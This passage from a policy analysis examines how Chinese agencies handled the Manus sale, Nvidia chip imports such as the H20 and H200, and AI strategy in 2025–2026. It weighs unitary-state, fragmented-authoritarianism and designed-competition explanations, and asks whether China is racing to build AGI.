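The events of 2026 can look like one coordinated policy. MOFCOM and the NDRC jointly lead the investment review, and officials from both attended the meetings with the companies. State media explained the Manus order and the October draft in similar terms. The decisions are also consistent with a single rule, under which foreigners may pay to use Chinese AI and download what the government allows companies to publish, but may not take over the people and technology behind it. A single planner could have designed that policy to serve both security and exports.

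The timing is harder to explain this way. Regulators could have stopped Manus much more easily when it moved to Singapore in the middle of 2025, but they acted only after Meta had bought it. MOFCOM then cited three areas of law, and the NDRC used a different one. The requirement to register a change of control might have made the order unnecessary, but it came almost six months later. This looks more like a government that generally wanted its companies to expand abroad, until a particular sale alarmed someone senior enough to override that aim.

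But a unitary actor can also change its policy. Meta's purchase showed that a company could leave China and be sold within a few months, and Mythos gave Beijing a new reason to think of models as weapons. Vague rules may be deliberate, because companies that are unsure of the limit tend to stay well away from it. The NDRC used a different law from those MOFCOM had named, but this is weak evidence of rivalry because MOFCOM helps lead the review that the NDRC announced.

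There was little sign of fragmentation in how the order was carried out. An American company gave up its purchase and Chinese investors lined up to replace it, with no public objection from any ministry or province. Who made the decision remains unknown. Xi might have ordered it, the intelligence ministry might have pressed for it, or the NDRC and MOFCOM might have agreed on it between themselves, and the one-sentence notice is consistent with all three.

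The October draft shows more of the balancing that the theory predicts. Its exemptions protect the ways Chinese companies earn money and win users abroad, much as the 2023 rules on generative AI exempted research but kept control of political content. The exemptions could reflect a compromise between security and commercial officials, or one group of officials weighing both aims. The difference matters to foreign investors because, if the agencies share a settled policy, investors can use the Manus order and the new catalogue to judge which deals will survive. But if security concerns override commercial ones case by case, officials could undo a deal after the buyer has paid, even if it fits the published rules.

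## The dispute over buying Nvidia chips

The export rules of October 2026 cover AI technology that leaves China, but Chinese officials have also restricted chips coming in. Since the summer of 2025, they have questioned Nvidia about its products, told companies to cancel orders and held chips at the border. Washington had only just agreed to release some of these chips. The restrictions are puzzling if China is simply racing for AI. Nvidia makes the best AI chips, Chinese developers are short of them, and a government that wanted above all to win would presumably buy as many as the United States would sell.

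### The chips in dispute

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Four Nvidia products that it has allowed at one time or another matter here:

- **H20.** A slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the American rules. It belongs to the Hopper generation.
- **RTX Pro 6000D.** A cheaper card, also made for China, from the newer Blackwell generation. It is mainly suited to inference.
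- **H200.** The most powerful Hopper chip, which Nvidia sells worldwide. It is no longer Nvidia's best but is still very useful for training.
- **RTX Pro 5500.** A card for powerful desktop computers, which costs about $11,400.

Nvidia's best data-centre chips, such as the B300, remain off limits to Chinese buyers. The main domestic alternative in 2025 was Huawei's Ascend 910C. This table uses Nvidia's published specifications and outside estimates for Huawei's chip:

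| | H20 | H200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | 148 | 989 | about 780 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Training depends heavily on speed, while inference often depends more on bandwidth, which is how quickly a chip can read its own memory. By these figures, Huawei's chip is about five times as fast as the H20 but has a fifth less bandwidth, so a company could reasonably prefer the H20 for running a chatbot. The H200 beats Huawei's chip on all three measures. Specifications also leave out software, and most developers have built their models with Nvidia's. Finally, buyers need chips in large numbers, and Chinese factories have struggled to make enough.

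### CAC's orders in 2025

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed its decision in July. On 31 July CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had "backdoors", hidden features that would let someone track it or shut it down remotely. The question had some basis, because American legislators had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August the *Financial Times* reported that CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had all discouraged companies from buying the H20.

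In September the same newspaper reported that CAC had also told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Regulators had asked Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with Nvidia's and concluded that domestic chips were now as good as any Nvidia was allowed to sell in China.

That is an industrial argument, so it is odd that an internet regulator acted on it. But CAC is responsible for network security, which gives it grounds to question a foreign supplier, and the big internet companies are used to obeying it. Other agencies may therefore have found it convenient to act through CAC. CAC issued the order, but the idea could have come from the NDRC, MIIT or the leadership.

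### The H200 and the approval process

After meeting Xi in late 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the American government began considering export applications case by case. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the chips are made in Taiwan and that the arrangement included a 25 per cent tariff on them when they entered the United States on their way to China. American officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

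The first signals from China were contradictory. In mid-January Reuters reported that customs authorities had told their agents the H200 was not permitted to enter the country, and that officials had called in technology companies and told them not to buy it unless they had to. By the end of the month Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, and that DeepSeek had conditional approval. Its sources said MIIT and MOFCOM had approved the purchases, but the NDRC was still deciding on the conditions. No chips had arrived by May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

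A narrower plan had emerged a few days earlier. The government would let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of H200s. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that each company would have to explain why it needed Nvidia's chips and could not use Chinese ones. The government might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The companies could use them for training, but officials wanted inference to run mainly on Chinese processors.

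The sale of an H200 to a Chinese company thus needed permission from both governments. Nvidia had to get an American licence. The buyer had to justify the purchase to Chinese officials, who decided case by case, and then Chinese customs had to let the chip in. China has published no rules for its half of the process, so a company could not know in advance which reasons officials would accept or how long they would take.

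ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the chips were supposed to remain in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, so chips can arrive there without entering the mainland.

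By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months. The American licences would have allowed ten companies to buy 100,000 chips each, or a million in total. The July plan would have let in less than a fifth of that, and the deliveries reported by November came to only tens of thousands.

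The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended 25 October. Even at $20,000 each, which is probably too low, that many chips would have cost $12 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other periods or through other companies, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two people believed.

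On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China, had resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). As of early December there was no sign that shipments had restarted or that China had approved large-scale imports.

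### Three options and who would prefer each

Chinese officials could let companies import Nvidia chips freely, ban imports, or allow limited numbers for training. In 2026 they moved towards the third option. The table shows what each option would mean for the main groups, based on their duties and business interests because most have not published their views.

| | Free imports | Limited numbers for training | No imports |
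|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and other chipmakers | Lose orders, and developers keep using Nvidia's software | Lose some training orders but keep most of the inference market | Gain a protected market, but may be unable to supply it |
| Model developers | Get the chips they want | Can train better models, but must adapt them to Chinese chips to run them | Fall further behind American rivals unless they can get compute abroad |
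| Security bodies | Must trust American hardware in important systems | Can keep it out of the most sensitive places | Avoid that risk, but have weaker Chinese AI to draw on |
| Economic planners | AI spreads faster, but Washington can cut off the supply | Serve both aims in part, and control who gets chips | Become independent sooner, but AI spreads more slowly |

Interests also differ within the groups. Alibaba and Baidu design their own AI chips, so they lose less from restrictions than a developer that only buys chips. Limited approvals also favour large companies. The buyers named in reports are large internet companies and DeepSeek, the country's best-known start-up. A small developer would find it harder to convince officials that its project needed American chips.

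Planners are in the most awkward position because they are responsible for both aims. The NDRC leads AI+, which needs plenty of cheap inference, but its draft plan for a national data-centre network favours domestic suppliers. Allowing imports only for training makes sense for an agency in this position. Domestic chips can handle inference more easily than training, and the volume of inference is growing fast. Relatively few companies try to train the best models, which is harder to do without Nvidia.

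Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer whom Feng interviewed, said that China might allow H200 imports because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon. Analysts told Feng that the plan was a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. The compromise's weakness is that it depends on Huawei making enough chips for inference and on Washington continuing to allow sales of chips for training.

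### How companies got chips anyway

Companies turned first to indirect purchases. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times as much as a year earlier. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which American rules forbid Nvidia to sell to China. Buyers would hardly have paid triple for servers with the ageing H200 if they had expected officials to release the Hong Kong stockpile soon.

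Renting compute abroad mattered much more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). A Chinese developer could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing them. The August licences left room for this, since a Chinese company can still use chips that must stay outside the mainland if it finds a data centre with enough power.

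Beijing therefore restricted imports of Nvidia chips more than Chinese companies' use of them. This protects domestic chipmakers' home market and hurts developers less than a complete ban on Nvidia would. It also means that some of the best Chinese models may depend on machines that foreign governments can switch off.

Washington began to close that route on 16 November, when it ordered overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. It also tightened licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The American government has since put the company on a trade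 blacklist, and Malaysia has restricted which companies its data centres may deal with, according to van Leeuwen's *Huang ist zurück bei Nvidia* (2026).

Companies also ordered millions of weaker chips. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, and orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. But one source in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) said that buyers might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested, and another said that Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. The headline of a later Tom's Hardware story, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, gives an even lower share.

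The orders overstate how many cards these companies would buy, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs. Even so, the companies would hardly have tried to commit billions of dollars to desktop cards if domestic chips had met their needs.

Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Chinese officials, reportedly from MIIT, signalled that some companies could buy the card because they were struggling to find enough compute for chatbots and agents. This departs from the July plan, under which inference, including running chatbots and agents, was supposed to go to Chinese chips. It also reverses CAC's position in September 2025, when the agency made companies cancel orders for another Nvidia card suited to inference. Demand had probably outgrown what domestic chipmakers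 could supply.

### One patient leadership or several agencies

This record has two main explanations. The first is that the leadership chose to accept weaker models for a few years in order to build a chip industry that nobody can cut off. Nvidia's sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, and Washington has shown more than once that it can stop those sales at short notice. Accepting weaker models for now could be sensible for a leader who expects the rivalry with the United States to last for decades.

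Much of the record fits the view that China acted as one. Officials rejected the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D once they thought domestic chips were as good. They made a limited exception for the H200, which domestic chips could not match, and reserved it for the work where the gap was widest. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November, companies that had been made to adapt to Chinese chips were better prepared than they would otherwise have been.

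This account explains the events of January less well. Customs treated the H200 as barred. About two weeks later, two ministries had reportedly approved more than 400,000 of the chips, yet none arrived for months. If the leadership had already settled on a small quota, it could have announced it before companies placed large orders.

The second explanation is that the policy emerged from bargaining among agencies. If MIIT, MOFCOM and the NDRC all had a say, and customs then had to clear the chips, each could hold up a purchase that the others accepted, which would produce approvals without deliveries. The July plan also looks like a bargain, since it gave training to the developers and inference to the chipmakers. The Hong Kong stockpile resembles the compromise at Danjiangkou, where the government built a higher dam than it was yet willing to fill. Both projects went ahead, but the disputed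 part of each sat unused.

But a single decision-maker could also have produced the delays, by using chip purchases as leverage over Washington. Trump and Xi met several times in 2026, and the American government wanted China to buy the chips. Withholding approval left Beijing with something to offer at the next meeting. China was using critical minerals in a similar way. On 24 November MOFCOM extended its pause on export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, days before it was due to end, even though the ministry had just accused Washington of violating the two leaders' understandings. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in The Straits Times, said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch".

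Diplomacy explains the timing better than it explains the conditions. Requiring a company to prove that Chinese chips cannot meet its needs and preferring domestic chips for inference both protect Chinese industry, and would make sense even if no summit were planned.

None of the reports directly shows Chinese agencies disagreeing about the chips. They differ mainly in how much they let a reader infer:

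- **Reports that name several bodies.** The most useful is Reuters' account from January 2026, in which MIIT and MOFCOM had approved purchases while the NDRC was still setting conditions. This shows divided responsibility, but the NDRC could have been completing an agreed procedure. The August 2025 report on the H20 names three agencies, and all three were discouraging purchases.
- **Reports that name one body.** CAC gave the orders in 2025, customs stopped the H200 in January, and MIIT sent the signals on the RTX Pro 5500. The change of agency could mean that industrial officials had prevailed over security officials, or only that the leadership had changed its mind and a different agency passed on the news.
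- **Reports that say only "Beijing".** The accounts of the July plan and the Hong Kong stockpile are of this kind. Reuters asked both MIIT and the NDRC about the stockpile and neither replied. It evidently thought that they were involved, but it had no information about their positions.

CAC originally objected to the H20 on the grounds that it might have backdoors. If officials seriously feared this, they should have feared the same of the H200, another Nvidia chip of the same generation. Yet tens of thousands of H200s have entered the mainland since August. CAC may have lost the argument, or Nvidia may have reassured it. The backdoor concern could also have been mostly a pretext for helping domestic chipmakers, in which case there was never much of a security case to overrule. Nothing published so far rules out any of these explanations.

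Disagreement is much easier to see on the American side. In November the Treasury secretary publicly said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, and Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his own staff to approve sales faster. According to The Straits Times, Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided, and recognised that American agencies have "different practices". Chinese ministries do not criticise one another in public, so their silence is poor evidence that they agree.

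The leadership probably set the direction, because every agency named in these reports favoured domestic chips at some point and none has publicly defended free imports. Several agencies seem more likely to have settled the numbers, exceptions and timing, though the evidence is circumstantial. Either way, the government was pursuing at least two conflicting aims: better models now and independence from American suppliers later. A forecast based only on the first would have been wrong about the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D and most of the H200s.

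## How far Xi Jinping's centralisation has ended the fragmentation

Several agencies seem to have influenced which Nvidia chips Chinese companies could buy. Xi has spent much of his time in power trying to reduce that kind of influence, so the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, which was built on interviews from the 1980s, may no longer describe how China is governed.

The case against applying the fragmented authoritarianism model today is that Xi has removed the conditions for bargaining. Agencies bargained because none of them could give the others orders, and because losing an argument had become less dangerous. Xi has placed Party bodies above the ministries and given officials new reasons to fear losing their posts. *China's Governance in the New Era of Xi Jinping* describes his goal as "fused authoritarianism", for which he looked back to the Mao era. Some of his tools have brought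 him closer to that goal than others.

### Party commissions and the 2023 reorganisation

*Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) counts ten Party commissions, which together cover all the main policy areas. A leading group mostly coordinates, but a commission can make policy and issue binding documents in its own name. Because a commission can give ministries orders, it addresses the central problem in the theory of fragmented authoritarianism.

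The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in March 2023, replaced four leading groups. Under the official plan, which CSET translated as *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), the commission deliberates on national strategy, chooses major research projects, coordinates the national laboratories and links civilian with military research. State media reported its first meeting in August 2023, according to The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023). Its director is Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and Xi's former chief of staff.

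MOST became the commission's office. It also stopped directly managing research projects and overseeing high-technology zones, and lost the money for both. The Diplomat described this as a demotion to administrative work. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* argues that MOST gained power, because other ministries will now treat its documents as expressing the wishes of the Standing Committee. Both may be right, since MOST has less to offer in a bargain but more authority behind its requests.

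MacroPolo also provides some of the best evidence that the new arrangement works. Acting through MOST, the commission compelled MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to adopt guidelines that recognise its oversight of major research projects. The transport ministry was drafting similar rules so that its own projects would stay eligible for central funding. Before 2023, MOST would have had to negotiate for such compliance.

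But research grants are a small part of AI policy. Private companies do most of the work on Chinese models, and they depend on grants much less than universities do. The commission's published duties do not mention AI. CAC belongs to a different Party commission, and the NDRC coordinates AI policy informally. If the two Party commissions disagreed about AI, someone senior to both would have to settle it, as in the disputes that Lieberthal and Lampton described. Naughton and colleagues expected bureaucratic conflicts to continue in different arenas after the reorganisation.

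The Politburo reviewed rules for the commissions in June 2025. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025) presented the commissions as a way to strengthen centralised leadership. According to Chinascope's *Heated Discussions on CCP's New Central Decision-Making Body and Power Shift*, the rules emphasise that the commissions should coordinate other organs without replacing them. Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* describes two opposite theories then circulating about Xi's hold on power. Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, doubted that the rules were a check on Xi and thought they would probably help carry out his decisions. Either way, the boundary between commissions and ministries evidently still needed clarifying more than a decade into his rule.

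### Many priorities at once

The new commission has successful predecessors. In 1962, after the split with the Soviet Union, China created a Party commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. It coordinated 26 ministries and 900 separate organisations, and it succeeded. But it had only a few targets, all military, and could give them almost unlimited resources.

Today's commission has scores of targets. For each, the government typically appoints a lead organisation, often a state-owned company or research institute, and builds a consortium around it. Naughton and colleagues describe one for devices made from gallium nitride, a semiconductor with civilian and military uses. It has 21 members, led by China Electronics Technology Group, and only two of its eleven companies are private. Provinces also organise consortia, which are not clearly separated from the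 national ones. Zhejiang alone planned fifty between 2023 and 2027.

When several consortia need the same engineers, somebody has to decide which comes first. A leader can do this for a few weapons programmes but hardly for hundreds of projects, so agencies and provinces have a reason to lobby for their own. Some Chinese specialists also want to limit the approach. Li Zhe, of a research academy for science and technology policy, argues that it does not suit innovation driven by market competition, a category that includes most work on chatbots.

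### Appointments and inspections

The Party has always controlled senior appointments, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign has made officials more afraid of losing their posts. In July 2022 the authorities began investigating two men important to the chip industry, Xiao Yaqing, the minister of industry and information technology, and Ding Wenwu, who ran the state's main semiconductor fund. The ministers in the 1980s studies of dam-building did not face a comparable risk.

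This is better evidence that Xi can punish officials than that he can guide them, because the fund had been investing for years before the investigation. Fear can also distort policy. Officials may start fashionable projects to avoid seeming disloyal, or put off decisions or hide bad news to avoid blame. Leaders then know less about what is happening, and Lieberthal counted poor information among the main practical limits on their power.

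### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan.

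The plan, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, is firmest about chips, calling for "decisive breakthroughs" and a special system for assigning talent. It also calls for coordinated planning of data centres, which Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the forum, reads as an attempt to regain central authority over where they are built. Provinces must submit their development plans to the NDRC, which checks that they match the national plan.

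Other passages in the plan leave provinces considerable freedom. Regions with "suitable conditions" may still expand their computing capacity moderately. The plan's targets for public services, the environment and security are binding, and officials assign them to particular bodies, but its targets for industrial development are indicative, which means the government only encourages them. A province that misses a target for its AI industry has therefore probably not broken an order.

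Such documents are much better evidence of what leaders want than of how much coordination actually happens. Tran makes this point about national AI strategies in general in *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), and finds that the available studies of China describe intended coordination, while its implementation still needs to be examined. Leaders' speeches have the same weakness. In July 2026 Ding Xuexiang called for full implementation of China's science and technology policies (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance*, 2026), but leaders say this whether or not implementation is going well. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the NDRC rejected a province's plan and the province then cancelled a data centre.

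### Bartley's hybrid

Bartley argues that neither the unitary model nor fragmented authoritarianism fits China any longer. The reason is securitisation, which means reclassifying an economic or technical matter as one of national security and so moving it to other decision-makers. Local governments and companies still have latitude in fields where growth and markets matter most, but the Party takes direct control of fields it considers strategically vital and makes the state, industry and research institutes work towards its goals. Bartley counts semiconductors, advanced computing and AI among these strategic fields.

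On this account, American export controls caused the shift towards central coordination, which Bartley dates to 2022. Local initiative worked while Chinese companies could buy what they needed abroad, but it could not replace the best foreign chips once Washington cut off access to them. China had aimed to make 70 per cent of its own semiconductors by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at about 30 per cent and the investment shortfall at US$1 trillion.

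The chip figures show why leaders wanted more control but not whether they got it. One of the two policy documents that Bartley cites as evidence of the shift is a data-centre plan from 2021, before the shift is supposed to have begun. Computing is also a weak example of central control, because hundreds of local governments and companies went on to build AI data centres, many of which stood idle. The Wire China similarly argues that China too struggles to carry out coherent strategies for its critical industries.

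The hybrid model works better at the border. A few central bodies decide what may enter or leave the country, as when they undid the sale of Manus, and counties cannot set up their own customs posts. Perry World House's *Engineering Competition* argues that China's tools for economic competition increasingly form one coherent legal framework. Securitisation seems to have given Beijing more control over foreign trade and investment in AI than over who builds what inside China.

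### Flexible authoritarianism and its critics

Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick prefer the term "flexible authoritarianism". They argue in *Beyond Fragmentation*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that Xi's leadership sets broad goals and lets ministries, state-owned companies, the military and even private firms choose how to pursue them. These agents must stay within the "bounds of the permissible", which are unwritten but which everyone is supposed to understand. Most of their leaders are Party members, and the Party disciplines or replaces those who go too far.

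One example from foreign policy is CEFC, a private company that was supposed to promote Chinese interests in the Czech Republic. Its senior figures were accused of corruption, and it failed to finance investments it had agreed to make. A state-owned company took its place. The case shows that the Party can replace an agent, but it did so here only after the agent had failed.

The idea applies fairly well to Chinese AI companies, which often adjust to political expectations without being ordered to. But Taylor and Garlick also argue that China's apparent inconsistencies are often deliberate and meant to disorientate rivals. If consistent and inconsistent behaviour both count as evidence of a strategy, no evidence could count against the theory. It also seems unlikely that Beijing let counties fill data halls with unsuitable chips in order to confuse a rival.

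Other scholars still find fragmentation under Xi, including in foreign policy. In *Fractured China* (2021), Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri draw on the fragmented authoritarianism literature to criticise accounts that treat the Chinese state as unitary and well coordinated. Summers, reviewing the book under the same title, says they add a newer development, domestic agencies acquiring roles abroad. MOFCOM and the NDRC, both of which now deal with foreign AI companies, fit that description. Zhuoran Li, writing in The Diplomat, accepts that Xi may be the most powerful leader since Mao but argues that even he cannot fully carry out his preferences.

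### Competition as part of the system

Another school of thought treats central control and local freedom as parts of a single system, so more of one need not mean less of the other. On this view, leaders set a goal, provinces and cities compete to meet it in their own ways, and leaders then spread what works and close down what does not. This school also holds that leaders knowingly accept duplication early in the process.

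This rests in large part on Heilmann's work on local policy trials. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), he called them "experimentation under hierarchy" and noted that a senior leader often protected them. The best-known case is the special economic zones that opened in 1980, including Shenzhen, which let leaders try foreign investment in a few places without committing the whole country.

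Yuen Yuen Ang calls a related process "directed improvisation" in *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016). Beijing directs by setting limits, defining success and rewarding officials who achieve it. Local officials improvise with the resources their area has. Ang argues that the central government has to encourage variety without causing chaos, select the results it wants, and help different places find different roles. Vague instructions can be useful because they leave room for solutions the leaders had not thought of.

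American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (summer 2026) applies this thinking to AI. A 60-billion-yuan national AI investment fund requires provinces to contribute their own money, which gives local officials a stake in the results. In January 2026 MIIT and other agencies set national goals for AI in manufacturing, including 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027, but left the details to local officials.

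Compute vouchers are an example of the competition. The NDRC encouraged them nationally in December 2023, and cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu now offer them. They typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting compute. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing's city government refunds 40 per cent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 per cent for foreign compute, so its local subsidy also supports the national aim of moving to Chinese-made compute.

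It is less clear that anyone designed the resulting pattern of provincial specialisation. American Affairs credits central planning with pushing Guizhou and Inner Mongolia to specialise in data centres, but later argues that provinces found their roles through their resources and existing industries, without instructions from Beijing. Central planning and local advantages probably both contributed to Guizhou's success, since Beijing made it a national hub and it had cheap hydroelectric power.

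The 15th Five-Year Plan shows more clearly that leaders sometimes want several groups to attempt the same thing. It endorses "open competition for key projects", in which the government publishes a technical problem and invites organisations to propose solutions, and "race-track" selection, in which teams compete with one another.

Central leaders do not seem to want local governments to compete everywhere. Xi complained that too many provinces were investing in AI and computing, and the plan tells officials to avoid redundant planning and inefficient investment. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, describe China's success in building high-tech industries but list destructive competition among local governments as one of its problems. The data-centre boom also differs from the experiments Heilmann describes, because counties across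 China built at the same time instead of waiting for results from a few places. Leaders probably designed the incentives to compete without being able to control how many places responded.

### Speed, duplication and reversals

The five positions can be compared by the predictions that follow fairly naturally from the scholars' arguments, though the scholars do not make most of these predictions themselves.

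| | Speed | Duplication | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full central command | Fast wherever leaders set a priority | Rare and brief | Sudden and the same in every agency |
| Hybrid (Bartley) | Fast in chips, computing and AI, uneven elsewhere | Rare in those fields, common elsewhere | Sudden in those fields, gradual elsewhere |
| Flexible authoritarianism (Taylor and Garlick) | Fast, but by different routes | Common until it harms a central goal | Frequent in tactics, rare in goals |
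| Fragmented authoritarianism | Slow where agencies need one another's consent | Common and lasting | Partial, with agencies sending conflicting signals |
| Designed competition | Fast in the provinces | Common at first, then falling | A period of freedom, then tighter control |

Policy moves faster when fewer bodies have to agree. A city can issue vouchers or build a data centre largely on its own, and many did so quickly. The general AI law, which needs agreement among several ministries, still has no official draft. This is evidence of designed competition among localities and fragmented authoritarianism among ministries. The science commission was only partly an exception. It could make other bodies follow its funding rules, but more than a year after the commission was created, the transport ministry was still writing its version of them.

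Duplication is hardest to reconcile with full central command and with the hybrid as Bartley describes it, because local governments overbuilt AI computing even though it was a strategic priority. Designed competition predicts both the overbuilding and that leaders will end it. They have partly done so by steering most new capacity to the official hubs, but towns and counties were still competing for new centres in mid-2026. Designed competition will look much stronger if most of the weaker projects close or merge over the next few years, but fragmented authoritarianism will be the better explanation if local investment companies keep borrowing to support them.

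**Reversals** are harder to use as evidence of fragmentation. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that AI policy has cycled between control and growth as China's view of its technological and economic position has changed. A single leader might loosen the rules when China seems to be behind and tighten them when it seems secure, without any ministry defeating another. The softening of CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI fits this explanation well.

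In January 2026, Chinese customs and the ministries apparently sent contradictory signals about Nvidia's H200 chip at the same time. This is better evidence of fragmentation than a change of policy over time, because agencies under full central command would change direction together. Fragmented authoritarianism explains the contradiction best, although an undecided leadership could have caused the same confusion.

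## Whether China is racing to build general AI

Even if Xi could make every ministry obey him, China would fit the picture of a single racer only if its leaders were trying to win the race that Americans have in mind. That race is usually for AGI. The debate over whether China is in it often runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- **China wants to lead in AI.** Hardly anyone disputes this.
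- **China wants to build AGI before anyone else.** Some Chinese companies say they want to build it, but the leadership's view is much less clear.
- **The Chinese government is paying for a concentrated effort to build AGI.** Nobody has publicly identified such a project.

China's 2017 national plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, including related industries worth 10 trillion yuan, according to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. But a country could lead in AI without building AGI first, by making the most robots or having the most widely used models.

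The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission assumed there was a race to AGI when it urged Congress in 2024 to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. The programme would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year government contracts. Its urgency depends largely on whether a rival might build AGI first.

In March 2026 *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by the Commission's own staff, described a different Chinese strategy. It found that China had gone "all in" on open-source AI, in which wide use of free models leads to improvements and then to still wider use. This is a plausible way to lead in AI, but an odd choice for a country that wants to be the only one with AGI, because rivals can download the models too.

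### A term with two meanings

Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is the usual equivalent of AGI, but *tongyong* can also mean "general-purpose". A chatbot that translates, writes code and drafts letters is already general-purpose AI, even if it falls well short of people at many tasks. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations, which are used in different contexts. An official who promises to develop 通用人工智能 may therefore mean AGI or simply better chatbots.

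The best evidence for the modest meaning comes from 2023. That spring, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo used the term for the first time when it stressed the technology's development. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate about whether China is racing to build general AI, points out that *People's Daily* explained the term a couple of months later. The newspaper contrasted it with "specialised AI" and described systems that could do many tasks, not systems that could outthink people. Party media often clarify the leadership's new phrases, so the article is a better guide than a dictionary to what the Politburo meant.

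William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the translation problem is a distraction. Interviewed by Kuo in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, they explain that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of how Chinese specialists use the term, but weaker evidence about the Politburo, whose own newspaper had given a different explanation.

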